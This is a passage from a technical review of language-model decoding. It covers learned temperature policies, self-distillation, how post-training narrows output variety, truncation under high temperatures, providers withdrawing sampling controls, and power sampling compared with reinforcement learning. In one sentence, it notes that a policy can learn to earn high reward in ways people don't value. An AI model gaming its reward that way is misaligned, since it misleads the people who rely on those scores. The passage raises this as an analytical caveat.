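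AutoDeco may be most useful when nobody knows in advance what users will ask. The best fixed temperature for Llama-Nemotron-8B was 0.8 on one maths competition and 0.3 on a set of science questions. A system deployed with a fixed temperature must use the same value for both, whereas AutoDeco's heads can adjust it.

AutoDeco can't repair every fault in the model distribution, because at each step it still keeps the tokens the model ranks highest and raises their probabilities to a common power. This could help with tasks such as naming a random US state, where only the cutoff was in the wrong place, but not when the model ranks an invalid token above a valid one.

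### Decoders trained on right and wrong answers

AutoDeco's heads learn to predict the tokens of existing solutions. Reinforcement learning can train a decoder directly on whether the final answer is correct. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, train a small network, which they call an adapter, to choose among a few decoding settings while the language model stays fixed. If the adapter chooses setting $a_t$ after observing the state $x_t$, and the answer earns reward $r$, training moves the adapter's parameters in the direction

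$$(r-b)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid x_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the adapter's probability of each choice and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward. Choices that led to a correct answer become more likely. The method never differentiates through the cutoff, so it needs no soft mask. On the other hand, one reward has to serve for thousands of choices. Su and colleagues could train the token-level version stably only after removing problems with very sparse or noisy rewards and skipping tokens where the model was already more than 95% certain.

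One version of the adapter chooses a setting once per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 71.7% with the best fixed setting to 72.9%, but the uncertainty is about 1.2 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the score rose from 11.4% to 14.5%, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points.

The other version chooses one of four temperatures at every token, and its results are far better. It also receives the number of tokens left before the length limit. On MATH, it scored 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for greedy search. When some of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores were 82.3% and 72.1%. Without the remaining length as an input, the gains over greedy search were 6 to 7 points instead of 9 to 10.

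This is the best evidence so far that varying the temperature within a text matters, but it needs replication. With the best fixed setting, Qwen3-4B solved 77% of MATH problems in eight attempts. The token-level adapter solved more in one attempt, using the same model and only four temperatures. AutoDeco also uses the model's internal vector at each token, yet it did no better than a well-chosen fixed setting. The difference between the two methods' results may come from training on final answers, from the information about length, or from some detail of the test.

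Su and colleagues also tested an adapter that observed only the entropy of the next-token distribution. It scored 72.0%, about the same as a fixed setting. The full adapter tended to be more deterministic where entropy was low, but they found no simple description of the rest of its behavior. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) reports a clearer pattern for a temperature policy that also reads the model's internal states. The policy used higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for calculations, recalled facts and final answers. Training adjusted the policy and the language model together, so the gains over fixed temperatures don't come from decoding alone.

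Trained decoders often still use a hand-set cutoff. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) trains a head to predict whether a partial solution will succeed, but the method samples only from the tokens that top-p at 0.95 keeps.

Decoders can be trained for goals other than correct answers. *TempQuant* (2026) uses AutoDeco's two heads on quantized models, which store their parameters at lower precision to save memory. The heads learn settings that bring the quantized model's output closer to that of the full-precision original, so the decoding rule is used to restore a learned distribution that compression has disturbed.

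### Simple self-distillation trains a model on its own filtered samples

Zhang and colleagues train the decoding rule into the model. In their method, simple self-distillation, a model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using an altered temperature and truncation. They then train the model on those solutions with the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss. They don't check whether the programs work, and they filter out only empty answers and one-line stubs.

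The table gives pass@1, before and after training, on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. Version 6 has 131 problems and version 5 has 374.

| Model | Version 6: before / after | Version 5: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 / 16.2 | 12.7 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 / 41.5 | 34.3 / 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 / 55.3 | 45.8 / 54.3 |
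| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 / 57.8 | 59.6 / 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 / 68.2 | 69.1 / 69.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 / 74.4 | 67.6 / 70.7 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points on version 6, and its score on the hardest problems rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. Before training, it solved 53.5% of all problems when given five attempts. After training, it solved slightly more than that in one attempt and 71.6% in five, so its answers had not all become alike.

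Zhang and colleagues tried out training and decoding settings on version 6, which may have inflated the gains there somewhat. The gains for the two Qwen3 Instruct models are also large on version 5. Qwen's "Thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before answering, gain much less. Qwen3-30B-Thinking gains 2.1 points on version 6, which is fewer than three problems.

Gains of that size can depend on the temperature used in testing. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports this for a related method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. After training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.4 points higher than before at a temperature of 0.6, but 1.5 points lower at 1.

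### Locks, forks and the conflict between precision and exploration

To explain why a model would improve by imitating itself, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, the code so far leaves only one correct token, such as the name of a variable that the next line must use. At a fork, several continuations are reasonable and lead to different solutions. For instance, a function that sorts a list could begin with a loop or a recursive call.

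A low temperature reduces errors at the locks because it suppresses the wrong tokens in the tail. At a fork, it also makes the model choose its most probable approach nearly every time, even if another would work better. A high temperature makes both the other approaches and errors at the locks more likely. Zhang and colleagues call this the precision-exploration conflict.

In an invented example, a program has one fork and thirty locks. At the fork, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to an approach that works and 0.8 to one that fails. At each lock, it gives 0.99 to the correct token and 0.001 to each of ten wrong ones. The program succeeds only if every choice is right.

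| Temperature | Right approach at the fork | All thirty locks right | Program succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12% | 98% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 87% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 26% | 23% | 6% |

No single temperature gives a success rate much above 15%. If the locks could not fail, a temperature of 1.3 would raise it to 26%.

Self-distillation is meant to stop the model from sampling wrong tokens at locks. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions at a temperature of 1.6, then applied top-k with $k=20$ and top-p with $p=0.8$. At one of the invented locks, the temperature lowers the correct token's probability to 0.88. This still exceeds 0.8, so truncation leaves only the correct token as the training target. After "The soup was", the same settings keep four words and make their probabilities more equal, with targets of 0.37, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.15. The same fixed rule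 therefore puts all the probability on one token where the model is nearly certain and spreads it more evenly over several where it is not.

The altered settings are essential, because a model learns nothing on average from its own plain samples:

$$\sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta\sum_v p_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

With truncation, the target distribution $q$ gives zero probability to every token outside the surviving set $A$. The loss at one position then splits exactly into two terms:

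$$-\log\sum_{v\in A}p_\theta(v)\;-\;\sum_{v\in A}q(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}p_\theta(u)}$$

The left-hand term falls as the model moves probability from the tail into $A$. The other term adjusts the proportions within $A$. Training lowers the logit of every excluded token in proportion to its current probability, so the truncation gradually becomes part of the model's own distribution.

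Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the top-ranked tokens held more of the total probability. At higher temperatures, more tokens survived truncation than in the original model, and the probability was spread more evenly among them. In the original model, usually little more than the top token survived, so raising the temperature had little effect.

### How much of the gain needs training?

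Zhang and colleagues tested whether better decoding could match the retrained model. They kept the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct at its recommended truncation settings and varied the temperature. Pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, at least 11.8 points below the retrained model. The retraining used no correct solutions from outside and no feedback on which programs worked, so the original model probably already contained the knowledge needed to solve the extra problems. They conclude that code models have abilities that fixed decoding does not bring out.

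No temperature in the sweep brought out this ability, but that doesn't rule out every decoding rule. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit on temperature, top-k and top-p. Applied in any order, they keep the top part of the model's ranking and raise the probabilities in it to a common power. The same settings have to serve every context, while training can change the ranking and treat contexts differently.

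The proof covers rules that apply each operation once. If training reached its target exactly, the retrained model would behave exactly like the original model decoded with a two-step rule, which applies the settings used to create the training data and then the settings for generation. Anyone could run that rule on the original model without training.

Zhang and colleagues' illustrative toy model has this property. To succeed, it must pick a good route, get through one fork and then pass three locks. With top-p at 0.8, the original model's best success rate is 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64. After self-distillation, the best rate is 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.1. But they construct the retrained version by applying temperature and truncation to the original's probabilities, so the original would also reach 13.8% under the two-step rule. The toy model shows that suppressing unlikely tokens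 at the locks before raising the temperature helps, but it gives no reason to think that this requires training.

Training a real network probably does more than copy the rule, because the network has to generalise from a limited number of samples. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in a stress test, where they sampled training data from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model trained on them still scored 48.1%, up from 42.4%.

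Correct programs can hardly explain that gain. An exact copy of the rule can't easily explain it either. Without truncation in the training data, the two-step rule reduces to a single higher temperature, because temperatures multiply:

$$\tau_{\text{effective}}=\tau_{\text{train}}\times\tau_{\text{use}}$$

The trained model did best at sampling temperatures of 0.8 to 1.1, so the original model should do equally well at 1.6 to 2.2 with the same truncation. But the original model never scored above 43.5% in the sweep. Either the sweep stopped below those temperatures, or training changed the model in ways the formula leaves out. Running the two-step rule on the original model would take little compute and would show how much of the gain needs training.

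Self-distillation still relies on decoding heuristics. A heuristic produces the training data, and truncating that data helps. In a shorter series of runs, the best result with truncated data was 49.7%, higher than any result without truncation. The retrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct still generates with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8. In the stress test, the gain depended on truncation during generation, because the untruncated training data had not removed the tail.

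Putting a rule into the parameters also has side effects because it changes how the model handles every task. On tests of maths, general programming, code understanding and general knowledge, the two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores. Smaller models' scores were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME problems, often because it wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number.

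### Accuracy is a poor guide to prose

On a maths test, any wording that reaches the right answer gets full marks. A decoder could therefore score well while removing most of the ways people might phrase a solution. Pass@k detects a loss of variety only if the loss makes some problems unsolvable. These experiments don't measure how much human writing the learned policies exclude, or how often readers would prefer the output.

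Wang and colleagues ran one small test of open-ended text, in which Qwen3-30B-Instruct role-played characters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the outputs. AutoDeco won 54.7% of comparisons against greedy search and 52.2% against sampling at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.95. The researchers don't report the number of comparisons or a margin of error, so the narrower lead could be chance.

They also measured AutoDeco's settings for 20 creative and everyday requests, such as a story about a cat. The average temperature was 1.18, about twice the figure for AIME problems, but the average top-p was 0.88, slightly lower than for AIME. The learned rule therefore made the probabilities of the words it kept more equal, but it still excluded the rest. Its training on maths solutions did not test whether those were the right words to exclude from a story.

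*Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) trains a policy to choose the temperature and top-p for summaries. The result still depends on what the reward measures. A reward that scores one summary at a time does not train the policy to preserve variety across many summaries.

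## Do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning make decoding heuristics unnecessary?

The most widely used learned generation policies come from post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) says that the vast majority of people who use language models only use "aligned" ones, which have been post-trained to follow instructions and behave safely. Post-training teaches a model to give answers people want rather than to imitate its original training text, and it usually concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Truncation may then have less to remove, but a concentrated distribution can be free of nonsense and still lack most of the variety in human writing.

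### How a reward changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Let $p$ be the model before this step and $q$ the model in training. A common objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

with the reward $r$ and the penalty strength $\beta$ as before. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, set out why this is equivalent to minimising $D(q\,\|\,p_+)$, where $p_+$ is the ideal solution given earlier,

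$$p_+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The trained model comes first in this divergence, so the average runs over what the model writes. That makes omissions cheap. A policy that drops half of the probability in $p_+$ and rescales the rest has a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. Under the forward divergence of maximum-likelihood training, the same omission would cost an infinite amount.

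Temperature scaling is a special case of the formula. If the reward for each text is its own log-probability under $p$, then $p_+(y)\propto p(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, which is a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$ applied to whole texts. With $\beta=1$ the temperature is 0.5. Truncation corresponds to a reward of zero for texts made entirely of surviving tokens and minus infinity for all others. Ordinary decoders don't match the formula exactly, because they rescale the probabilities after every token instead of once for the whole text. The difference may be small in practice, since Tan and colleagues accepted over 95% of the samples when they used an accept-or-reject step to correct for it.

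A reward fitted to human judgements can change the ranking of words, which these decoding rules can't do. Suppose raters like precise complaints, so "salty" earns two points more than every other word in the soup example. With $\beta=1$, its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.32 and it overtakes "hot", which falls from 0.40 to 0.29. No temperature would put "salty" first, and top-k or top-p would remove it before removing "hot".

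A small $\beta$ gives the reward a very strong influence. With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer earns one point less than another, its relative probability falls by a factor of about 22,000.

### The trade-off between probability and reward

Tan and colleagues derive a relation between reward and the original model's probabilities. Taking logarithms of the formula for $p_+$ gives

$$\log p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}=\log p_+(y)+\log Z$$

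In a large sample from $p_+$, the average of $\log p_+(y)$ is close to the negative entropy of $p_+$, so the average of the left-hand side is close to a constant. A sample with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average probability under the original model. Tan and colleagues call this a probability-quality trade-off.

The result is weaker than its name suggests. In a large sample from one fixed policy, the average reward and the average log-probability each settle near their expected values, so neither can vary much in exchange for the other. Changing the decoding rule can shift both averages substantially, but it also changes the entropy, and with it the constant. Whether the trade-off holds across decoding rules is therefore mostly an empirical question.

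Their main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for helpfulness. They generated 2,000 responses under each of 25 combinations of truncation and temperature, with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Individual responses that were more probable under the original model tended to receive higher reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Across resampled collections of these responses, however, average reward and average log-probability under that model had a correlation of −0.93, so the settings that produced more probable responses had lower average reward.

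At a temperature of 1, every truncation rule that Tan and colleagues tried gave a lower average reward than plain sampling. The lower reward may not mean that the responses were worse, because the scores came from the same reward model used to train the model, and a policy can learn to earn high reward in ways that people don't value. The study had no human ratings. Tan and colleagues also report less reward for top-p at 0.95 than for the stricter 0.90, which conflicts with the general pattern of truncation lowering reward.

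### Does truncation still improve accuracy?

Problems with known answers can be graded without a reward model. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open post-trained models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, the school maths problems used in the min-p dispute, and MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten options each. The study graded 232,700 answers. Its main comparisons varied only the decoding settings and kept the questions, prompts, length limits and grading fixed.

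On MMLU-Pro, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation. The other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa calls the first group fragile and the second robust. The table shows accuracy for the six fragile models and three of the robust ones.

| Model | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
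| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |

The fragile models mostly failed by never reaching an answer. As temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, the share of their responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer did not rise. One Llama-3.1 response began with a sensible accounting method and ended in a string of unrelated words. In a sample of responses that had hit the limit, an AI grader labelled all eight from Llama-3.1 at 1.3 as degenerate, and all eight at 0.7 as coherent but cut off.

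This is the compounding of errors that GPT-2 showed at a temperature of 1. An invented example shows why it can start so abruptly. Suppose 100,000 nonsensical tokens are each a billionth as probable as the top token. At temperature 1, their combined probability is about 0.01% per step, so a 400-token answer has a 4% chance of containing one. At temperature 1.3, the chance is 99%. If another model gives each of those tokens a hundredth of that probability, its chance at 1.3 is only 13%. At temperature 1, both models would usually produce normal text. La Rosa doesn't identify why real models differ, but a modest difference in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens could be enough to explain it.

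The benefit of truncation differed between the same two groups of models. Ten of the models also ran with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ at $n=1$, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest. Temperature divides all logits by the same number, so it never changes which tokens top-nσ keeps. The next table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy for a fragile model and a robust one, averaged over several levels of numerical precision.

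| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7, no truncation | 47.8% | 61.9% |
| Temperature 1.3, no truncation | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Temperature 1.3, top-p | 16.0% | 62.8% |
| Temperature 1.3, top-k | 26.8% | 61.2% |
| Temperature 1.3, min-p | 39.5% | 62.9% |
| Temperature 1.3, top-nσ | 48.8% | 61.5% |

Every rule raised accuracy at temperature 1.3 on the fragile models that had these tests. On Llama-3.1, top-p recovered the least accuracy, partly because the software applied temperature before truncation, which let more poor tokens into the set. With truncation first, top-p reached 37.5%. On the six robust models, no rule clearly improved on plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points.

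Sampling from the tail of unlikely tokens can still ruin a robust model's output. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro, and at 2.0 they answered almost nothing correctly. At most, post-training had made truncation unnecessary within a range of temperatures.

Post-training can also change how wide that range is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same base model (the model before post-training), yet when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, one lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and the other lost 38. La Rosa did not test the base model itself, so the comparison can't show whether either form of post-training made it less sensitive to temperature.

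La Rosa concludes that twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy at ordinary temperatures, the exception being Llama-3.1-8B at 1.0. That count looks too high, because Hermes-3 lost 10.7 points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, slightly more than Llama-3.1 did.

The study is also too small to rule out useful gains from truncation. Each task had only 50 questions, with three attempts at each sampled setting. The main MMLU-Pro questions all came from business, though a second set from all 14 subjects gave similar results for three models. The statistical upper bound on the largest gain for the robust models was 9 points, so the results are compatible with the gains of up to 3.4 points that AutoDeco's learned settings achieved over plain sampling. The models also answered without extended reasoning. In a small check with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro,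 compared with 2.7 in the main test, perhaps because longer answers give errors more time to build up.

The tests also measured accuracy, not prose quality or variety. A high temperature may be the only way to get several different stories from a model with a very concentrated distribution.

### What post-training does to variety

West and Potts compared Llama-3.1's base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's instruction-following model. The other three came from Tulu, an open post-training recipe. One used supervised fine-tuning on example responses (SFT), one used DPO, a form of preference training, and one used the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

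When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, while all the post-trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 slightly more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. Adjusting the temperature to account for the difference in entropy did not remove this stronger bias.

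When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained models most often gave ten different numbers. A fair random generator would do that only about once in 650 attempts. Its most common result is three repeats, which was also the most common result for the base models.

Predictability has a measurable cost in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could read their probabilities and always countered the likeliest move. They sampled at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution, so truncation could not have caused the losses. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models:

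| Player | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses | Hide-and-seek: found |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal random player | 0 | 14% |
| Base model | −15.0 | 24.5% |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 46.9% |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | 65.1% |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | 66.8% |
| Meta's version | −50.1 | 69.0% |

The seeker always looked in the most likely of the seven hiding places, so the last column is also roughly the average probability that the model gave to that place. Fine-tuning on examples increased predictability the least. The versions trained on preferences were much more predictable, as one would expect from an objective that penalises omissions only lightly, although comparing four training recipes can't isolate the cause.

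In a small contest with human judges, the base models also wrote the most original poems, while the post-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones. It is reasonable to want both qualities, but a reward built from people's preferences between single answers will probably favour the pleasant poem each time.

Samples alone can't always show how much of this concentration belongs to the model and how much to its decoding rule. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, separated the two by computing the probability of every answer directly. For a number $n$,

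$$P(n)=\sum_{s}\Big[\prod_i p_\theta(s_i\mid \text{prompt},s_{<i})\Big]\;p_\theta(\text{stop}\mid \text{prompt},s)$$

where $s$ runs over two spellings of the number, with and without a space in front. The probability of stopping keeps "1" separate from "17", which begins with the same digit. After rescaling over the valid answers, Ansari measured the distance from a uniform choice among $N$ numbers as

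$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big|P(n)-\frac1N\Big|$$

which is the share of probability that sits on the wrong numbers. For numbers from 1 to 30, it can range from 0 to 0.967.

In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. The distance rose by 0.115 to 0.831, with a median of 0.482. The base version of Gemma-3-4B had a distance of 0.135 and showed no preference for 17, while the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Every number in the range is a valid answer, so this is a failure of shape calibration, not of ranking valid answers above invalid ones.

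The number chosen most often differed between models. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, so post-training did not simply teach all the models the same popular answer. But for numbers up to 100, the tuned models almost never chose a multiple of ten, while the base models did so about as often as expected by chance.

Top-p at 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance at a temperature of 1. Ansari concludes that the concentration comes from the model's own distribution. The comparison of base and tuned models without truncation supports that conclusion well. The small effect of top-p is weaker evidence, because this setting removes at most 5% of the probability at each token and could hardly have produced a large change. Lowering the temperature had a larger effect in one case. Without truncation, the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's most likely number rose from 0.358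 at a temperature of 1 to 0.579 at 0.7.

Decoding can't easily restore the lost variety. If Gemma's choice were a single token and the other 29 numbers shared the remaining 0.0004 probability equally, it would take a temperature of about 3.3 to lower the probability of 17 to one half. La Rosa's robust models had already collapsed at 2.0. Strict truncation that kept exactly the thirty numbers would prevent the collapse here at any temperature. For a request with a known list of answers, Ansari recommends restricting the choice to that list or using an ordinary random number generator, but neither remedy works for a poem, which has no such list.

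It is less clear that the base models were right about numbers, because people also favour 7. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a digit, so a nearly uniform model doesn't imitate human choices either. The number tests measure whether a model follows a request for randomness, and a model can fail them whether its output has become more or less like human text. Ansari also tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters and mainly used one wording of the request. The prompts differed too, since the base models were given two worked examples and the tuned ones a chat-style request.

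### Which settings providers still offer

By December 2026, the main commercial providers had withdrawn most sampling controls from their newest models.

| Provider and models | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Omit; some values return an error |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning off |
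| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored |

Anthropic had already given the same instruction for Fable 5.1, and the change began earlier in the year. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, lists the removal of all three parameters among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates that model to 16 April 2026.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that option, so outsiders can't compute an exact answer distribution for them the way Ansari did for open models.

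Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the model ignores custom values, so an old program can keep running without the settings its author chose. Schmalbach, a software developer, writes in a blog post summarising Google's migration guide that later generations will reject requests containing custom values. According to the same post, Google advises using written instructions when an application needs more consistent output.

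For the earlier Gemini 3 series, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default temperature of 1.0, because lower values may cause loops or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. This fits the idea of a learned generation policy. Reinforcement learning rewards the text that a model produces under particular sampling settings, so the trained model may work well only under those settings. The guide doesn't describe Gemini's training in enough detail to confirm this.

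Providers that remove the controls may still be using decoding heuristics. A service can apply its own temperature or cutoff to every request without mentioning it in the documentation that tells customers to leave the parameters out. Even a stated default temperature of 1.0 doesn't show whether the service also applies a cutoff.

The defaults for open models are easier to inspect, and they vary widely. La Rosa found a temperature of 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a suggested 0.15 on Mistral's model cards, and 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. By default, llama.cpp's server also applies top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05. Many people who run a post-trained model at home therefore use three truncation rules at once, perhaps without knowing it.

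## Can the decoding rule mislead a test of what a model knows or does?

Test results describe a generation policy, but people usually quote them as facts about a model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested two small models on the programming problems in HumanEval. With ordinary sampling, Phi-3.5-mini solved 21.3% and Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.9%. At a low temperature, Phi-3.5-mini solved 58.5% and Qwen2.5-7B solved 52.4%. A developer choosing between them for programming would therefore pick a different model depending on the temperature used in the test.

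### Sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens

Karan and Du were mainly interested in a decoding rule that might bring out more ability than a low temperature does. It aims to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer $x$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(x)=\frac{P_\theta(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'}P_\theta(x')^{\alpha}}$$

They used $\alpha=4$ for reasoning tasks. A temperature of 0.25 uses the same power but rescales after every token.

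An invented example shows the difference. A solution to an algebra problem begins with "Factor" (probability 0.4) or "Suppose" (0.6). "Factor" has only one possible continuation, and "Suppose" has three equally likely ones.

| Rule | The "Factor" solution | Each "Suppose" solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

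The "Factor" solution is the most probable complete answer, yet lowering the temperature makes it rarer, and greedy search never produces it. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that can follow a first token, then raises the sum to the fourth power. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power before adding, which gives less weight to a branch whose probability is split among many endings. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes temperature as comparing next tokens "without information about the answers they lead to".

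However, the power distribution favors the most probable solutions whether or not they are correct, so the method relies on those solutions usually being right. If all three "Suppose" solutions are right and the "Factor" solution is wrong, plain sampling succeeds 60% of the time and the power distribution only 16%.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The system takes its current draft $x$, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it to get a new draft $x'$. It then accepts the new draft with probability

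$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P_\theta(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{P_\theta(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The unknown sum cancels out of the ratio. The system extends the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites after each block. On maths problems, this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

Karan and Du compared the results with versions of the same models that had undergone reinforcement learning on maths problems.

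| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
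| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on maths for both Qwen models, and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. Its 60-point lead on programming for Phi exaggerates how it would compare with successful training, because reinforcement learning lowered Phi's programming score. Ordinary sampling at a low temperature produces much of the improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

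### Replications and objections

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains when the maths test was repeated on three other base models. Power sampling raised MATH-500 scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which is 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added, compared with about 86% in Karan and Du's results for the two Qwen models. Part of the discrepancy comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues started from a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. If we measure Karan and Du's gains from their low-temperature scores instead, power sampling achieves 61% and 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning. These shares are still far larger than in the replication, and differences in models and training may explain the rest.

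On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Ten rewrites per block may have been too few, because the researchers allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens but kept the original number of blocks, which made each block more than twice as long as in the original study.

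Repeated ordinary sampling uncovered almost all of the ability that power sampling did. When Qwen3-4B had eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it solved 408 of the 500 with ordinary sampling and 400 with power sampling. It solved only two problems with power sampling that it did not solve with ordinary sampling. Power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve some of the time.

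Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that changing a small share of tokens can nearly double a model's score. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. The trained model supplied those tokens, so the result can't show that the base model had the whole ability by itself. In another test, forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised the score to 13.2%. This is better evidence of what the base model can do by itself, because the word contains no information about the problem.

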